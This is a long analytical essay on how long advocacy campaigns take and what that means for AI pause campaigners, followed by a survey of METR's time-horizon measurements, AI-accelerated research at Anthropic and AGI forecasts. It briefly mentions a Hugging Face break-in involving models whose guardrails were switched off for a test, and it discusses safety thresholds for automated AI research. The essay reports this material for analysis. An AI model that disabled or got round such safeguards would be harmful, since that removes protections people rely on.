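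Some of this progress was later reversed. President Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement, President Biden rejoined it, and Trump withdrew again. In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, whose climate spending some people expected to reach a trillion dollars. Second Thoughts traces the act to decades of work by policy groups that had drafted the details and built trust with politicians. In 2025 a new Congress ended many of the act's tax credits early. The world emitted roughly 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2025, up from about 24 billion in 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol.

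Those decades still brought progress. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in the early 2020s, by which time solar power was cheaper than coal. China, which many campaigners had dismissed as an obstacle to climate action, now makes more than 80% of the world's panels. The spread of clean energy in China is a large part of why scientists have dropped some of the worst warming scenarios. Climate advocacy fell well short of its goal but made the future less bad, which counts against the premise that late or partial results are worth little.

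AI campaigners can't count on falling prices to help them as they helped climate action. Climate action was slow because billions of people burn fossil fuels and replacing the equipment costs trillions. It sped up when clean energy became cheaper than fossil fuels, which gave even governments that cared little about warming a reason to switch. AI safety measures cost far less, but Second Thoughts expresses doubt that safe AI will ever outcompete unsafe AI on price or performance. China found an export industry in solar panels, but a country that holds back on AI gets nothing comparable to sell.

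The climate record is also discouraging for anyone waiting for a disaster to change minds. Neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to anything close to the action needed. *Notes from the other existential risk* explains this using the writer Roman Krznaric's view that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready for use, all at once. Climate had the crises and the ideas for years before it had a sizeable movement. This supports PauseAI's plan to organise in advance, but it also suggests that most crises will pass without a surge of protest. After the Hugging Face break-in, some people soon pointed out that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the models' guardrails for a test.

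According to the same essay, campaigners made a mistake by treating adaptation to a warmer world as surrender. Al Gore called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness" in 1992 and had changed his mind by 2008, but by then flood defences and similar work had been underfunded for years. Supporters of a pause could make the same mistake about the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor want, which would help if the pause came late or never came.

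### Campaigning against a date

Climate campaigners have often tried to hurry people with deadlines. In August 2008 a British group began a 100-month countdown, after which it thought the world would probably be unable to avoid irreversible climate change. In 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. Many activists and newspapers shortened this to "twelve years to save the planet", which presented the requirement for meeting one target as a deadline for preventing the end of the world.

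The 100 months ran out at the end of 2016. Nothing visible happened that month, as is usual when a deadline is set for a gradual process. By contrast, when warming passed 1.5°C in 2024, campaigners had to persuade their own supporters that it was still worth carrying on.

These targets did some good. *Notes from the other existential risk* says that they focused minds and gave advocates something to hold governments to. It also blames constant talk of doom for denial and helplessness, but this is one campaigner's impression of frightening messages in general, so it can't show how much harm the target dates did.

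In the 1980s, Surgeon General C. Everett Koop called for a smoke-free environment by the year 2000. In 2000, 23.3% of American adults still smoked, but this didn't discredit the campaign. Koop had set a date for a goal, so missing it meant there was more to do. But when a date predicted for catastrophe passes, people think either that the warning was false or that the fight is over.

AI campaigns that name a year for catastrophe risk both reactions. Many people joined PauseAI UK in September 2026 after hearing of a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade. Even if that figure is right, there is a 90% chance that humanity will survive the decade, and many people will then remember the warning as a mistake. *AI 2027* has a similar problem, because far more people will remember the title than the range of two to ten years that its makers gave.

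The climate argument that every fraction of a degree matters also fits AI's gradual harms, but it doesn't fit a loss of human control. Second Thoughts treats that loss as the one real threshold, but nobody knows where the threshold is or can honestly say when it would be crossed.

A campaign can tie its urgency to an event instead of a date, as the Future of Life Institute's conditional ban on superintelligence and Amodei's waiting period both do. Campaigners can also set a deadline for their own demands, as Koop did. They could, for example, ask for a testing law to be in force by 2028. If they miss the deadline, a political defeat will be easier to explain than a failed prediction that the world would end.

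## How long other campaigns took

Tobacco is only one case, and people often choose it because it was slow. Among studies of whole groups of campaigns, one found a typical length of about three years and another found 45. The studies covered different kinds of campaign, but they also defined the start and end of a campaign differently, and some left out every campaign that failed.

### Where the decades come from

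*Audacious Philanthropy* (Ditkoff and Grindle, 2017), from the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy that advises philanthropists, examined 15 large social changes of the past century. Nearly 90% of them took more than 20 years, and the median was about 45 years.

Many of these weren't campaigns for a law. The list includes *Sesame Street*, an Indian chain of eye hospitals and the teaching of CPR, as well as marriage equality and the end of apartheid. The study also seems to date success late. In its press release, Bridgespan (2017) described the 20 years as the time the efforts took "to diffuse results". For child car seats, the study cites the 98% of American children who travelled in one by 2006, but Tennessee passed the first state car-seat law in 1978, and every state had such a law by the mid-1980s.

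Bridgespan's second study, *Betting on the Tortoise* (Foster, Solomon and colleagues, 2024), looked only at US policy. It found that ten national advances took about 25 years on average, with at least 40 smaller wins along the way. The study counted from when campaigners created an organisation to drive the policy through until a major federal victory.

| Policy advance | Clock starts | Federal victory | Years |
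|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter prison sentences | 2007 | 2018, First Step Act | 11 |
| Marriage equality | 2003 | 2015, *Obergefell v. Hodges* | 12 |
| Disability rights | 1974 | 1990, Americans with Disabilities Act | 16 |
| Legal abortion | 1955 | 1973, *Roe v. Wade* | 18 |
| Social Security | 1930 | 1950, amendments to the Social Security Act | 20 |
| Environmental protection | 1951 | 1972, Clean Water Act | 21 |
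| Women's suffrage | 1890 | 1920, Nineteenth Amendment | 30 |
| Gun rights | 1977 | 2008, *District of Columbia v. Heller* | 31 |
| Abortion restrictions | 1974 | 2022, *Dobbs v. Jackson* | 48 |
| Legal marijuana | 1970 | 2022, president backs decriminalisation | 52 |

Half of the ten campaigns took 20 years or less, and the two longest raise the average. But even the fastest took 11 years. For AI safety, 11 years counted from 2023, when PauseAI began, would end in 2034.

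Several of the dates are debatable. American women had organised for the vote since 1848, which would make the suffrage campaign 72 years long. The National Rifle Association was founded in 1871, but the study counts from 1977, when hardline opponents of gun control took over the association's leadership. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, only five years after the study's start date, but the study's end date is 1950, when the act was amended.

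The researchers count marriage equality as taking either 12 years, from the founding of the group Freedom to Marry, or 22 years, from a 1993 court ruling in Hawaii that first made legal marriage look possible. In those 22 years campaigners won 88 smaller victories and suffered at least 23 major setbacks, and at one point they had lost 30 state ballot measures in a row. At the start of 2008 same-sex couples could marry only in Massachusetts, but by the time the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 they could marry in 37 states. Most of the visible progress therefore came in the last third of the campaign, after organisers switched from arguing about tax and hospital visits to talking about love and commitment.

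State campaigns can get results much sooner than national ones. Inseparable, a mental health group that started in 2021, had helped pass 23 bills in 11 states by 2024. In 2012, two hundred fast-food workers walked out in New York to demand a minimum wage of $15 an hour. Just over a decade later, 14 states had reached that level or were on their way to it, while the federal minimum was still $7.25.

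Both Bridgespan studies include only campaigns that won, so they can't show how likely a campaign is to succeed. They may also make success look slower than it usually is, because the researchers picked famous and difficult changes and so probably left out quick wins, such as a rule passed in eighteen months. The 40 smaller wins don't prove much either, since failed campaigns may have had plenty of small wins too. The case for patience also comes from people with a stake in it. Solomon ran Freedom to Marry's national campaign and now works for a firm that advises donors on advocacy.

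Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, avoided this problem by choosing issues at random. They asked lobbyists in Washington to name the last issue they had dealt with, and followed the 98 issues this produced for about four years. Policy changed on 41% of them. The Progressive Policy Institute noted that significantly more issues had changed after four years than after two, and suggested that a longer study might have found change on more than half. If the remaining issues had kept changing at the same rate, half of the 98 would have changed after a little over five years.

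Five years is far less than 25, but many of the issues were small, such as how much Medicaid pays social workers in nursing homes. The easier ones probably changed first, so the true wait may be longer. The change also wasn't always the one a given campaigner wanted.

### Governments that fell within a year

Campaigns to bring down governments have been much faster. Ilker Kalin, a visiting scholar at Stockholm University, led a study of 381 campaigns between 1945 and 2013 that aimed to change a regime, expel an occupier or win self-determination. According to Stockholm University's *Nonviolent movements not only win — they win faster*, 30% of the nonviolent campaigns achieved their goal within a year and 51% within three years. For violent campaigns, the figures were 9% and 13%. These percentages include campaigns that failed, which Bridgespan's figures leave out.

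Nonviolent campaigns become less likely to succeed the longer they last, according to *A long walk to freedom?* (Williamson, 2018), which analysed 250 violent and nonviolent campaigns. People stopped turning up, and soldiers became less likely to change sides. The protests that overthrew governments in Serbia, Georgia, Kyrgyzstan and Ukraine between 2000 and 2005 each took a few months at most. Longer campaigns may do worse partly because weak governments fall first, which leaves the long campaigns facing strong ones.

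Bridgespan tells donors to be patient, while Williamson's result suggests that activists in the fourth year of a campaign should be worried. The two are easier to reconcile because Kalin and Williamson count from when a campaign is already visible, which leaves out years of quiet preparation. Kalin advises activists to consider waiting to launch visible action until they have a broad base. That advice supports PauseAI's early recruiting but not its early protests, which were tiny.

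Activists in democracies have relied heavily on this research. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled an earlier dataset of 323 campaigns, none of which failed once 3.5% of the population had taken part in a single peak event. Extinction Rebellion adopted this "3.5% rule" and aimed for mass disruption in capital cities. In Britain, 3.5% of the population is about 2.4 million people.

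In *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, Matthews (2020), a member of Extinction Rebellion who wanted it to succeed, argued that the movement had misread the evidence. The dataset consists mainly of campaigns against autocrats and occupying armies, while Extinction Rebellion was working in liberal democracies. According to the Commons Library, which publishes resources for activists, Chenoweth also says that the findings may not apply to campaigns for reform, and that most successful campaigns never reached 3.5%.

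Protesters can defeat a dictator by getting soldiers and officials to stop obeying, and they have won once the dictator leaves. Campaigners for AI regulation need the government to stay in office, adopt new rules, and keep paying inspectors and enforcing those rules for years. An elected government can also tell a crowd to wait for the next election, which is a much better answer than a dictator can give. So Kalin's figures show how quickly a large crowd can force a crisis, but very little about how long it takes to get a working law.

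The two kinds of campaign are alike in one way, in that their targets depend on people's cooperation. AI companies depend on relatively few skilled people, so if many researchers refused to work on frontier models, the effect might be something like soldiers changing sides. A few have resigned so far, and more than a thousand have signed statements while staying in their jobs.

*Updating Nonviolent Campaigns*, which introduced a newer version of the dataset, reports that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has declined since 2001. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, re-examined Chenoweth and Stephan's book and found some misreported results and no clear basis for its claim that nonviolence works much better than violence. AI campaigners who don't intend to use violence can ignore that comparison, but Williamson drew on the same data,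 so the findings about speed deserve some caution too.

### Four quick results and one quick defeat

Campaigns over technology, weapons and the internet are closer comparisons for AI, and some of them moved quickly. The times in this table run from the first large mobilisation or public warning, and the last column shows what this measure leaves out.

| Campaign | Clock starts | Result | Time | Earlier groundwork |
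|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPA and PIPA internet bills | May 2011 | January 2012: Congress shelves both | 8 months | Campaign against a similar bill in 2010 |
| Genetically modified crops in Europe | 1996 | June 1999: five governments block new approvals | About 3 years | Green groups raise doubts from the 1980s |
| Landmine treaty | October 1992 | December 1997: 122 states sign | 5 years | Treaty of 1980 limits some uses of mines |
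| Montreal Protocol on ozone | 1974 | September 1987: governments agree the treaty | 13 years | Little |
| US nuclear freeze | 1980 | Never enacted | – | Campaigns against nuclear tests in the 1950s |

SOPA and PIPA would have let American courts order internet companies to cut off foreign websites accused of piracy. A Senate committee approved PIPA unanimously in May 2011, and SOPA was introduced in the House that October. On 18 January 2012, the English Wikipedia shut down for a day in protest, thousands of other sites joined in, and Google collected millions of signatures. Within two days, the leaders of both houses had postponed the bills, and Congress never revived them. This is the fastest case by far, but the protesters had some of the world's most visited websites on their side. AI campaigners would be asking many of the same companies to accept limits on themselves.

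European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops had almost no success for a decade. Then, in March 1996, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Mad cow disease badly damaged trust in officials who called food safe, although it had nothing to do with genetic engineering. GM crops reached Europe the same year. British opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% between 1996 and 1999. Several countries banned crops that the EU had approved, and the big supermarkets stopped selling products with GM ingredients. In June 1999, five governments said they would block new approvals, which amounted to a moratorium.

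The campaigners did this without huge crowds. They occupied offices dressed as superheroes and stripped at a food summit, and newspapers helped them a great deal. They also had Green party allies in several governments. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimated that protest raised the chance of the moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. This is one person's informed guess. Harrison has taken part in AI protests and spent only a few hours on most of the essay's cases, though much longer on this one.

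The landmine campaign is the best example of a fast treaty. Six organisations founded the campaign in October 1992. After negotiations that required every country's agreement produced only weak limits, Canada invited any willing government to return within about a year to sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 governments signed, and the treaty took effect in March 1999.

The landmine campaigners succeeded by leaving out the hardest countries. The United States, Russia and China never joined. That was acceptable because every country that gives up mines saves some of its own farmers and children. A treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would leave out most of the companies it was meant to control. The landmine ban still has 162 members, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

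The ozone treaty came 13 years after chemists warned about the chemicals it restricted, but only 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Americans soon bought fewer aerosols, and the US banned CFCs in most of them in 1978. International progress then stalled until May 1985, when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and in 1990 they strengthened it from cuts to a full phase-out. Harrison estimates that protest made only a small contribution, 5 to 25 percentage points for the early national bans and 1 to 10 for the tightening of the treaty. Experts who advised governments probably mattered more.

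The nuclear freeze campaign made the demand closest to PauseAI's. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 about a million people marched for the freeze in New York, and that November voters approved it in eight of the nine states that held a referendum on it. The House of Representatives passed a weakened resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected it. President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in the 1984 election.

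Joseph Miller's most hopeful scenario for PauseAI UK ends with a million people marching on Westminster. The nuclear freeze campaign got a million marchers within about two years but did not win a freeze. It may have influenced Reagan, who softened his position in 1984 and in 1987 signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. Harrison estimates that protest made Reagan's change of direction 20 to 40 percentage points more likely, and the treaties 5 to 15 points more likely. The campaign might therefore look less like a failure judged from 1987 than it would have to a supporter in 1984.

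A tactic can also spread quickly without speeding up the result. In the mid-1980s, American students built replicas of South African shantytowns to press their colleges to sell investments linked to apartheid. Matthews describes a study by the sociologist Sarah Soule, who found that colleges with shantytowns sold these investments more slowly than those without, possibly because students built them where the administration was most stubborn. Other campuses copied the tactic because it got into the news, before anyone had checked whether it worked.

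### Blocking is easier than enacting

The SOPA and GM campaigns both won by stopping something. The freeze campaign needed Congress, the president and the Soviet Union to act, and it lost. Baumgartner and colleagues found the same advantage in their random sample, where one of the best predictors of a lobbyist's success was whether the lobbyist was defending existing policy. Money mattered much less than people expect. Resources explained under 5% of the difference between success and failure, according to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*.

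One of their cases shows how hard it can be to enact even a popular change. In 1898 Congress put a tax on telephones, then a luxury, to help pay for the war with Spain. A century later nearly 100 groups wanted to abolish it, and nobody had organised to keep it. In May 2000 the House voted to end the tax with only two members against. The Senate had other priorities and never took it up. Supporters attached the measure to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for unrelated reasons. By the next Congress the budget surplus was gone, and the proposal died in committee.

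To enact a federal law in the US, campaigners have to get it past committees, both houses of Congress, a possible filibuster and the president. Opponents can stop it at any of these points, often just by raising doubts about an untested idea. In Europe, the rules favoured campaigners against GM crops, because companies couldn't sell a new crop without EU approval. A few determined governments could hold up the whole industry by refusing to give it.

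Physical projects give opponents a similar chance. Harrison describes a planned Harvard test of equipment for spraying sunlight-reflecting particles into the upper atmosphere. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, objected in an open letter. About a month later, Harvard's advisers put the test on hold, and it never took place. In Kazakhstan, then part of the Soviet Union, a movement against nuclear testing began in 1989 and made the authorities cancel 11 of that year's 18 tests. The test site closed two years later.

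Campaigners for a pause on AI would have to get a new policy enacted, even though a pause sounds like blocking something. Companies in most countries don't need anyone's permission to train a more powerful model, so if governments do nothing, training continues. AI campaigners are in the same position as the people who wanted to abolish the telephone tax, except that AI campaigners have well-funded opponents.

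A licensing law could reverse this. If a company needed approval before it trained or released a model, delay would help campaigners, and they could oppose one model at a time, as Europeans did with crops. They would still have to get the law passed. But if campaigners can get only one measure, this is a good reason to prefer a weak approval requirement to a strong duty to publish information. A government can make approval harder later, whereas a company that has published its safety report is free to go ahead.

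Meanwhile, campaigners can already block some things by opposing bills that would preempt state AI laws and fighting planning permission for data centres. But the other side can keep trying. Opponents of SOPA had already fought a similar bill the year before, and would have had to fight again if Congress had brought SOPA back.

### Few targets, ready substitutes and early work

The landmine and ozone treaties required governments to act, so blocking can't explain all the fast results. Campaigners also did better when they had only a few organisations to persuade. Farmworkers in Florida spent years marching and hunger-striking against tomato growers, with little effect. Then they targeted the restaurant chains that bought the tomatoes. Students at 22 universities and schools forced out Taco Bell restaurants or sponsorships, and in 2005 the chain's parent company agreed to pay an extra penny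 a pound towards wages. Other chains followed, and the growers had given in by 2010. The workers succeeded because the chains worried about their customers, not because the workers had become more numerous or angrier.

AI campaigners also have few targets, but a pause would cost those companies far more than a penny a pound. Harrison also points out that both reflective-particle experiments that campaigners opposed came from universities, which are more sensitive to public pressure than companies with billions invested. By that reasoning, the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities did much more of the leading research.

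The GM and ozone campaigns moved quickly in large part because substitutes were available. European supermarkets could replace GM soya with ordinary soya, and shoppers hardly noticed. Manufacturers could replace the CFCs in spray cans with other gases or fit a pump. Refrigerators were harder, but by 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, thought it could produce replacements within about five years if regulation created a market for them. It also supported international limits. Similarly, armies that gave up landmines still had their other weapons.

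The public could make do with existing AI models, but for a company or an army that wants to stay ahead, the only substitute for a more capable model is an assurance that rivals won't have one either. An AI treaty would therefore benefit more from ways to check that everyone has stopped building more capable models than from better safety technology.

Nearly every quick victory followed a slow beginning that people forget. Campaigners had worked on GM crops for about ten years before the public took any interest, and scientists had studied CFCs for eleven before the ozone hole appeared. The GM campaign took three years counted from 1996 and the CFC campaign took 28 months counted from May 1985, but each took about 13 years counted from the start. That is still about half of Bridgespan's average, and AI safety researchers could fairly claim that their own early work began well before 2023.

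### Why policy stands still and then jumps

Political scientists have several explanations for this pattern. John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on US health and transport policy in the 1970s, described three streams that mostly run separately: problems that people have noticed, proposals that experts have developed, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when a new problem or a change in politics gives somebody a chance to join the three. Windows close quickly, so an advocate who starts drafting a proposal after one opens is usually too late. Kingdon thought that advocates spend most of their time "softening up" officials and the public, so that an idea is already familiar when a window opens.

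For AI, the break-in at Hugging Face drew officials' attention to a problem, and the midterm elections changed the politics. Under Kingdon's theory, campaigners should have a bill ready now, but they can't use the theory to predict whether the policy window will still be open when the new Congress gets to work.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain the long quiet periods with a theory called punctuated equilibrium. Governments can pay attention to only a few subjects at once and leave the rest to small groups of specialists, who usually like things as they are. Pressure builds up without much effect. Then something changes how people see the subject, and new participants such as courts, states and rival committees get involved. Each one attracts others, and policy can change a lot quickly.

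Their best-known example is American nuclear power. In the 1950s it had enthusiastic press coverage and a friendly regulator. As critics drew attention to accidents and waste, they found allies in Congress, the courts and state governments, and by the end of the 1970s utilities had stopped ordering new reactors. A smaller example comes from a Cato Institute review of the lobbying study. The US limit on sulphur in petrol barely changed for many years, and then the Environmental Protection Agency cut it by 90%.

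If this theory is right, the average length of a campaign is a poor guide for anyone in the middle of one. Marriage equality took 22 years, but at the start of 2008 the campaign had won only one state in 15 years, and a supporter who assumed that pace would continue would have expected it to take centuries. But a campaign that is about to win can look exactly like one that never will, and a sudden change can go in the wrong direction, as American climate policy did in 2025.

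Nelson Polsby divided eight new US policies of the mid-twentieth century into two kinds. Some went from idea to decision very quickly, usually in a crisis and with few people involved. In February 1947 Britain told Washington that it could no longer support Greece and Turkey, and by May Congress had approved American aid instead. Others needed years of incubation, in which experts worked out the details and politicians built support. Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, became law in 1965 after more than a decade of proposals.

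Most quick government action on AI belongs to Polsby's first kind, including the Trump administration's sudden restrictions on several models in the summer of 2026. Officials make these decisions in private within days or weeks, so movements have little part in them. A movement can contribute more to the second kind by keeping an idea alive through years of incubation. A binding treaty with inspections looks like the second kind, unless a crisis forces the United States and China to improvise one.

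Paul Sabatier argued that researchers should follow a policy for a decade or more before they judge what changed it. In his account, each policy area contains rival coalitions of officials, campaigners, companies and researchers. Coalition members seldom give up their basic beliefs, but they do learn from evidence about which methods work. A government takes about ten years to adopt a policy, try it, see the results and revise it. Anyone who judges the policy sooner may mistake a temporary setback for a failure, or a law that nobody enforces for a success.

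Baumgartner and colleagues found that lobbyists almost never changed the terms of a debate within four years, but suspected that such changes do happen over much longer periods. They gave the example of the death penalty debate, in which years of DNA tests that cleared prisoners gradually turned public attention to wrongful convictions.

Sabatier meant the ten years as advice on how long to watch before judging the result, though people sometimes quote it as the minimum time that change takes. The SOPA protesters needed less than one year. PauseAI has existed for three and a half years, so by Sabatier's standard nobody should decide whether it worked before 2033. Many of its members doubt that they have that long.

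## How much time AI progress leaves

PauseAI can wait until 2033 for a result only if advanced AI takes at least that long to arrive. The best-known measure of how fast AI is progressing comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

### Measuring AI by the length of a task

METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of them to find out how long each takes. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

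The time horizon measures how hard a task is, and a model usually finishes several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains why a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do half of a programmer's two-hour jobs. The tasks come with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and models do worse on messier work. A model's success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

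METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that AI models' time horizon has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, and every 130.8 days since 2023. The first rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 each year, and the second by about 7.

METR's old tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so it added much longer and more open-ended ones for its November update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so a doubling time of roughly four months remains the best current estimate for software. Models did much worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests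 useful. This didn't surprise Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to take decades to change society.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make a model's horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

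Equal steps on METR's scale also aren't equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that half-hour tasks were almost as easy for models as two-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth overstated how much models had improved, and the same rate of growth today represents more real improvement.

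### What METR found at Anthropic

The four-month doubling time applies to public models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is now speeding up AI research there. METR's staff, who took no payment, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

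METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

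According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up in AI progress. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the speed-up, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further one over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions included METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up and, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the analysis of bottlenecks. METR kept the right to say what kinds of evidence were missing.

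Anthropic's published claims about its own pace warrant some caution. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company had already passed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

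### One jump or the start of many

A doubling of pace would shorten the time available, but what matters more is whether the pace will double again. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it might. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster each researcher must be working to double a company's progress:

1. AI improves through more computing power and through better methods. If computing power is growing no faster than before, better methods have to account for the whole speed-up, so researchers must be finding them about 2 to 3 times as fast.
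2. To find better methods, researchers need to run experiments, which also take computing power. If labour and computing power matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour. Finding methods 2 to 3 times as fast then takes researchers who work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Methods get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. To sustain the faster pace for several months, the figure has to keep rising, and it might now be about 10.

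Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up, of about 12, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. If better AI speeds up researchers further, and they then build better AI sooner, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests a possible explanation that is more mundane. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them at scale to reason step by step. Anthropic's models didn't speed up similarly until late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic got the same one-off benefit a year later. If so, progress is faster than before but won't necessarily keep accelerating.

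Anthropic's account gives this some support. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company said that the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview, a big step forward in spring 2026, came from human research without significant help from AI. METR also thinks other causes contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. METR's claim is about what keeps the pace up now. The public evidence isn't enough to decide between that claim and nostalgebraist's.

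### Forecasts from 2027 to 2065

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. In April and May 2026, it asked them when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition, under which AI must beat very good professionals at almost all their non-physical work for no more than five times the cost.

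In August, Anthropic asked its staff and a sample of US adults about a narrower achievement, and it published the answers in October as *The AI expectations gap*. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI that codes so well that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that in April the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, got the earliest date here by extending the trend in Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. A simple model by Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, gives a later date.

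| Who, and when in 2026 | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, April–May | AI "can outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" | Median 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
| Superforecasters, April–May | The same | Median 2047, if it happens by 2100 |
| Anthropic staff, August | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% expect it |
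| US adults, August | The same | 39% expect it |
| Kokotajlo, April | AI fully automates coding | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April | The same | Mid-2030 |
| Kwa, February | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Todd, November | AI does nearly all of Anthropic's research | Plausibly the end of 2027 |

Kokotajlo's team revised its forecast again in the summer, to slightly earlier dates. The team's simplest method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's middle guess was that they worked twice as fast with AI, a gain of 100%. He expected the gain to double every five months and thought full automation would correspond to programmers working 20 times as fast, a gain of 1,900%. Growing from 100% to 1,900% takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months, which would put full automation in spring 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, as the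 team's reading of Anthropic's staff surveys suggests, the same growth would take 15 months, putting full automation in autumn 2027.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In early November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, the newest dated statement from a company, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Amodei was urging the industry to slow down during the weeks when METR was measuring this acceleration at his company.

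### Why the dates are so far apart

Much of the gap arises because the forecasts are about different events. An AI could replace every programmer and still be a poor lawyer, or make one discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize without being good at ordinary office work. The panel's event also requires a commercial product and agreement among most of the panelists, which could come some years after the first such system. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if companies went as fast as technically possible, so its dates leave out any delay that a movement might cause.

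People also disagree about how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers. This is easy in coding and mathematics but hard for choices of research direction, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was right. METR found that models did poorly on judgement, which suggests that progress carries over slowly. If AI research needs a lot of judgement, the feedback loop that Cotra describes could stall while AI kept getting better at writing code.

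The part of the panel's forecast that can already be checked has been too slow. When the survey began, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030, but at one doubling every four months, models would get from three hours to eight in about half a year.

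People closer to the measurements have also underestimated AI progress. Cotra's middle guess for the 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote a post called *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Misjudging software tasks is a reason to take the early part of the panel's range seriously, though it doesn't show that 2050 is wrong for every occupation. The panel also answered six months before METR's findings at Anthropic came out.

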